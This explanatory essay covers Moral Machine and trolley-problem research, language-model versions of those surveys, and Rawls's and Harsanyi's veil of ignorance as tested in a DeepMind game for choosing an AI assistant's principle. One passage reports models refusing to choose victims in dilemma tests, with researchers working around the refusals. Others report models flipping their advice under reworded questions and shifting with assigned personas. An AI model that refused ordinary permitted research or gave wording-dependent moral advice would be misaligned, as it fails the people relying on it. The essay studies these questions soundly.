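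The preference for saving the young is not just a product of the forced choice, though its size depends heavily on the question. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) used a definite rule as the third option: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Of 102 participants, about 90% chose such a rule over favouring one gender, but only 41% chose one over favouring the young or the old. In Bigman and Gray's studies, the figure for age was 77% when the third option was to "treat equally" and 61% when it was worded in terms of killing.

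Paulo and colleagues also point out that "treat everyone equally" doesn't determine what a car should do. If a car is about to hit a mother and her child but could swerve to save either one, following a rule to stay on course would treat them equally but kill both.

### Putting the survey to language models

Researchers soon gave the same dilemmas to language models. Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on text descriptions of the accidents and estimated how much weight each model gave to the nine factors. Like people, the models mostly preferred to spare humans and save more lives, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people on several other factors. The models' preferences were also more extreme, and a model might nearly always choose a group that people only leaned towards.

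A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), covered more than 50 models. Larger open models came closer to the human averages, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones. In *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* (2024), Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated the dilemmas into over 100 languages and tested 19 models. The models' agreement with human judgements varied considerably with the language of the question.

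Research from 2025 casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences for such a survey to measure. Jiseon Kim and colleagues told models to answer as people of various backgrounds. They found that the assigned persona, especially its politics, changed the models' decisions more than the same differences in background change real people's decisions. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that most of the models they tested on moral dilemmas were biased towards answering "no", so a model could reverse its advice when the researchers reworded the question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

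*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used the survey to compare agents that researchers had trained on different values, one self-interested and another following a Kantian rule. In early tests, the models often refused to choose a victim, and the researchers needed a way around the refusals, which brings back Bigman and Gray's objection. A refusal might be only a trained habit, or it might be the closest a model can get to answering that it should not rank people by age or status. Researchers can't tell which once the prompt rules out refusing.

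### What agreement with the majority would show

A model that matched the worldwide averages perfectly would favour executives over homeless people, as the website's users did in the dilemmas but not on the sliders. Most of those users would apparently want the model to ignore social status, and a developer who wanted the same should count that part of the match as a failure. The averages also combine clusters of countries that disagree, so a model can move closer to the worldwide average while moving away from the views of the people it serves.

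Even one person's preferences can conflict, and a model can't follow both. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but would rather buy one that protects its passengers.

If a model's answers to trolley problems agree with people's, that is some evidence that it has learned what people tend to say about these cases. This kind of survey would also catch an alarming failure, such as a model that consistently saved cats over children. But the Moral Machine results have been public since 2018, and a model could reproduce them from its training data without applying them to anything else. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of alignment, which concerns what a system does when it pursues a task for someone.

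A test closer to Foot's purpose would use pairs of cases, and Thomson has a good pair that is much less famous than the footbridge. In one case, a faulty heating system is sending lethal fumes towards a hospital room with five patients, and we can divert them to a room with one. In the other, a ceiling is about to fall on the five, and the pump that would hold it up will release lethal fumes into the room with one. Thomson thought that diverting the fumes is permissible and starting the pump is not. A tester could present both cases to a model as decisions for the software that runs the building. Both involve the same number of deaths, and the one patient would die in the same way.

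The tester would check whether the model's verdict stays the same when only the wording or the patients' names change, and then ask it for the principle behind any difference it sees between the two versions. The important step is then to look for a new case in which that principle gives an answer the model rejects, as Thomson did in response to Foot with the bystander case. If the model keeps reciting the principle while rejecting what it implies, it has not been reasoning from it. Passing would help predict what the model will do in situations that no survey covered, but it would not make the model good, since the model could consistently apply a terrible principle.

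In 2020, Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to the bystander, loop and footbridge cases. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice the one man in the bystander case and least willing in the footbridge case. Foot wanted to explain this kind of contrast, but the pattern can't settle which verdicts are right. In 2008, Thomson changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not throw the switch, because he has no right to impose on another person a sacrifice that he would not make himself. Her score would have fallen on a test that rewarded agreement with the majority. Foot's standard is whether her new principle also gives the right answers in the other cases.

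## The veil of ignorance as an experiment on choosing AI principles

People who vote on how machines should treat people can favour those like themselves. The philosopher John Rawls designed the "veil of ignorance" to remove this temptation when people choose the basic principles of their society. Behind this imaginary veil, nobody knows what their place in that society will be. In 2023, researchers at the AI company DeepMind turned the idea into an online game in which volunteers chose a principle for an AI assistant before they found out whether the assistant would help them.

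### Rawls's argument

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles free and rational people would agree on for their society's basic institutions. Behind a veil of ignorance, they don't know their class, talents, moral beliefs, attitude to risk or generation. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Each wants more of the things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. A rich man might normally argue that welfare taxes are unjust, and a poor man that they are just, but behind the veil neither knows which argument would benefit him.

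Rawls argues that these people would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, which society may not trade for economic gains. The second allows inequalities of income and power only if the better positions are open to all and the inequalities benefit the worst off. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle. It lets entrepreneurs earn more than unskilled workers, for example, as long as narrowing the gap would make the workers poorer.

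Rawls's argument uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He accepted that this is usually a poor rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it rational when you have little basis for estimating probabilities, you care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options might leave you with a life you couldn't accept. He believed the choice behind the veil meets all three conditions. That choice is also permanent, so nobody can renegotiate after discovering that they belong to a persecuted minority.

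### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953, as Rawls acknowledges in a footnote, but drew a different conclusion from it. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a wealthy man who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official. This is only a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose as though he had the same chance of being each of the society's n members, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. His expected utility would then be

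(1 ÷ n) × U₁ + (1 ÷ n) × U₂ + ... + (1 ÷ n) × Uₙ

which is the society's average utility. A rational chooser would therefore pick the society with the highest average.

Suppose that two societies protect liberty and opportunity equally well but have different incomes:

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Second quarter | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Third quarter | $40,000 | $60,000 |
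| Richest quarter | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Average | $35,000 | $50,000 |

The difference principle favours A, where the poorest people have twice as much as in B. Harsanyi's rule favours B if utility rises in proportion to income, and also on the more realistic assumption that each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. If $10,000 counts as 0 and each doubling adds 1, average utility is 1.73 in A and 1.94 in B. But if the poorest quarter of B had only $5,000, its average would fall to 1.69, and Harsanyi's rule would favour A, as the difference principle does.

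Harsanyi objected that someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were virtually certain. A person who cared only about expected income would prefer A only if the chance of landing in the poorest quarter reached 70%, but the actual chance is 25%. Maximin would also require you to choose a bad job in New York over an excellent one in Chicago if taking the better job meant flying, because the plane might crash. In another of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, which he considered absurd.

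Rawls has an answer to the medical case, because he had written that his principles do not cover dividing goods among particular people. He also agreed that maximin is wrong for everyday risks like the flight. He has a harder time answering Harsanyi's complaint that the smallest gain to the worst off would outweigh any loss to everyone better off.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality more than about decision theory. Rawls wanted to model an agreement between autonomous people who owe each other something in return, while Harsanyi wanted to add up everybody's utility from an impersonal standpoint. If that is right, better arguments about probability will not settle which version of the veil to use.

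### Gabriel's proposal for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought the veil into the debate about alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines would not solve the problem. Reasonable people would still disagree about whether the theory was true, so its supporters would be imposing their values on everyone else. He therefore asks how people who disagree about morality could fairly choose principles for AI.

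The veil is one of Gabriel's three suggestions for choosing AI principles. The others are to look for principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights, and to combine people's views through voting and public discussion. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They might also want to keep opportunities for human control. Since they would not know how rich they were, they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this view, an AI system would not count as aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people.

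Gabriel kept Rawls's question about what people *would* choose but applied it to AI. He expected the answer to vary with the kind of AI, because a personal assistant and a system that runs public services need different rules. Whether Rawls's own principles apply to AI companies depends on what counts as one of a society's basic institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a paper on Rawls and AI, describes a dispute over whether these include private corporations or only bodies with legal power to coerce.

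### The harvesting game

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, 2023). They excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions and analysed the choices of the remaining 2,101.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some much denser than others. Each tree harvested from a participant's own field increased their bonus. An AI assistant could harvest extra trees for some players. The researchers told participants that they had been picked at random to choose the assistant's principle, and that the other players would never know who had chosen. In most of the studies, the researchers also said that the other players were human, when in fact they were computer programs.

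Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. The first, "Collect as many trees as possible", led it to help players in the dense fields, where it could gather more. The second was to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. The researchers assigned the fields at random. They told the control group which field they had before the choice, and put the other group behind a veil of ignorance by telling them only afterwards.

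The veil made people more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged players in four of the five studies:

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic game | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Basic game, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants moved a character around a field | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
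| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If 25% of people chose this without the veil, about 46% would choose it with the veil. With an odds ratio of 9.3, the figure would be 76%. The two large studies give the best estimate of the effect's size because the first study's estimate is very imprecise.

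In study 5, participants saw charts of how each principle would distribute the trees, but no description in words. The lack of a clear effect suggests that the word "disadvantaged" may have contributed to the effect in the other studies. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a post on the company's website, gives a more favourable impression by reporting that the pattern emerged in all five versions.

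After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people now had a selfish reason to switch. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of those who chose from behind the veil kept to that choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, the veil made little difference (29% and 33%). However, the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody expected to lose money by sticking to a principle.

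### The reasons people gave

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants why they had chosen their principle. People behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality more often than other participants in every study except the fourth, where the difference was not significant. One participant, who didn't know which field they would get, wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

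In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by the researchers' statistical measure. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political views for 2.5% or less. The researchers concluded that the veil gets people to think about fairness and does not work only by making them cautious.

The 51% figure probably overstates the role of fairness. Participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the most disadvantaged players will naturally call the choice fair, whatever led to it. A concern for fairness also does not easily explain Study 4. Participants in that study knew the other players were bots, so no other person could gain or lose, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off player. They may have wanted to insure themselves against getting a sparse field, or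 they may have responded to the wording as they would have with real people.

### What the participants' choices can justify

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what it would be rational to choose behind the veil, but Weidinger and colleagues present them as making rival predictions about what people will choose. Rawls's imaginary choosers all have the same information and reason equally well, so any argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. He wrote that we can therefore consider just one of them, selected at random. A majority vote has no role in this argument, and the volunteers' disagreement with each other shows that they were not in the situation he described.

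Rawls also considered why anyone should care about an agreement that nobody has made. He answered that the veil expresses restrictions we already accept, for instance that people should not tailor principles of justice to their own advantage. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Rawls was trying to work out what our existing convictions imply, not to create new obligations.

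The volunteers made real choices, but this does not give their principle any more authority over other people. They chose a rule for one round of a game, and they can't consent for everyone a real AI system will affect.

The game also hid much less than Rawls's veil does, since participants still knew their own politics, moral beliefs and attitude to risk. They resembled Harsanyi's chooser more closely, because they could reasonably assume a one in four chance of getting each field. On that assumption, every extra tree for the group added a quarter of a tree to a participant's expected harvest, so participants would maximise their expected bonus by having the assistant collect as many trees as possible. Most people behind the game's veil chose to help the disadvantaged instead.

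The game meets none of Rawls's conditions for using maximin, even though the result seems to support him. Participants could estimate the probabilities, more trees always meant more money, and the worst outcome was a smaller bonus from a study that usually took under half an hour. Rawls's argument gives them no reason to be so cautious. Their choices may show generosity or a dislike of inequality, but he didn't appeal to either.

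The experiment changed another of Rawls's ideas. He used "reflective equilibrium" for the state we reach by adjusting our principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Weidinger and colleagues tested for what they call "reflective endorsement", which is choosing the same principle again after a change of field. A person could do this out of stubbornness, without reconsidering anything.

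The researchers write that evidence of this kind can inform the debate over which principles are right by identifying promising candidates, but can't conclusively settle it. They think preferences carry more weight when people keep them even against their own interests. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel add that experiments like theirs should not determine the principles for AI on their own, because choosing them requires "democratically legitimate avenues". They also point out that their participants were a relatively small online sample from the United Kingdom.

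Rawls's method offers some support for this modest use. He tested principles against the judgements we are most confident about, and he trusted those judgements more when self-interest was unlikely to have distorted them. An experiment that hides people's interests from them could help find such judgements. He also wanted principles that people would keep supporting once they lived under them, and the follow-up question gives a little evidence of whether they would.

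Even so, the evidence supports a comparison between only two options. In earlier experiments on distributing income, Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Participants choosing a principle for the assistant were not offered this one. Rawls's warning about the medical case also applies here. He thought our intuitions about dividing goods among particular people may be a poor guide to designing a society, and helping four players harvest trees is closer to dividing goods among particular people.

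### Later uses for AI systems

*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a later paper, uses the veil of ignorance as a model for deliberately withholding information that could bias a decision by a person, an institution or a machine. This use keeps the experiment's practical idea that a designer can arrange ignorance, and it does not rely on Rawls's claim about what everyone would agree to.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which cites both Rawls and the harvesting experiments, returns to hypothetical agreement. It proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that affected people would reach, using shortcuts when a full analysis would take too much effort. Critics could examine Rawls's reasoning in a long book, but such a system would have to estimate many agreements quickly. Experiments with real people could help check those estimates, although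 they would face the same difficulty of separating what people choose from what they have good reason to accept.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) discusses Rawls alongside research on language models' social biases and on whose opinions they reflect. A model can favour one group over another without belonging to either, because it has learned from what people wrote and from how they rated its answers. Telling it to imagine that it doesn't know its place in society would not remove what it has learned.
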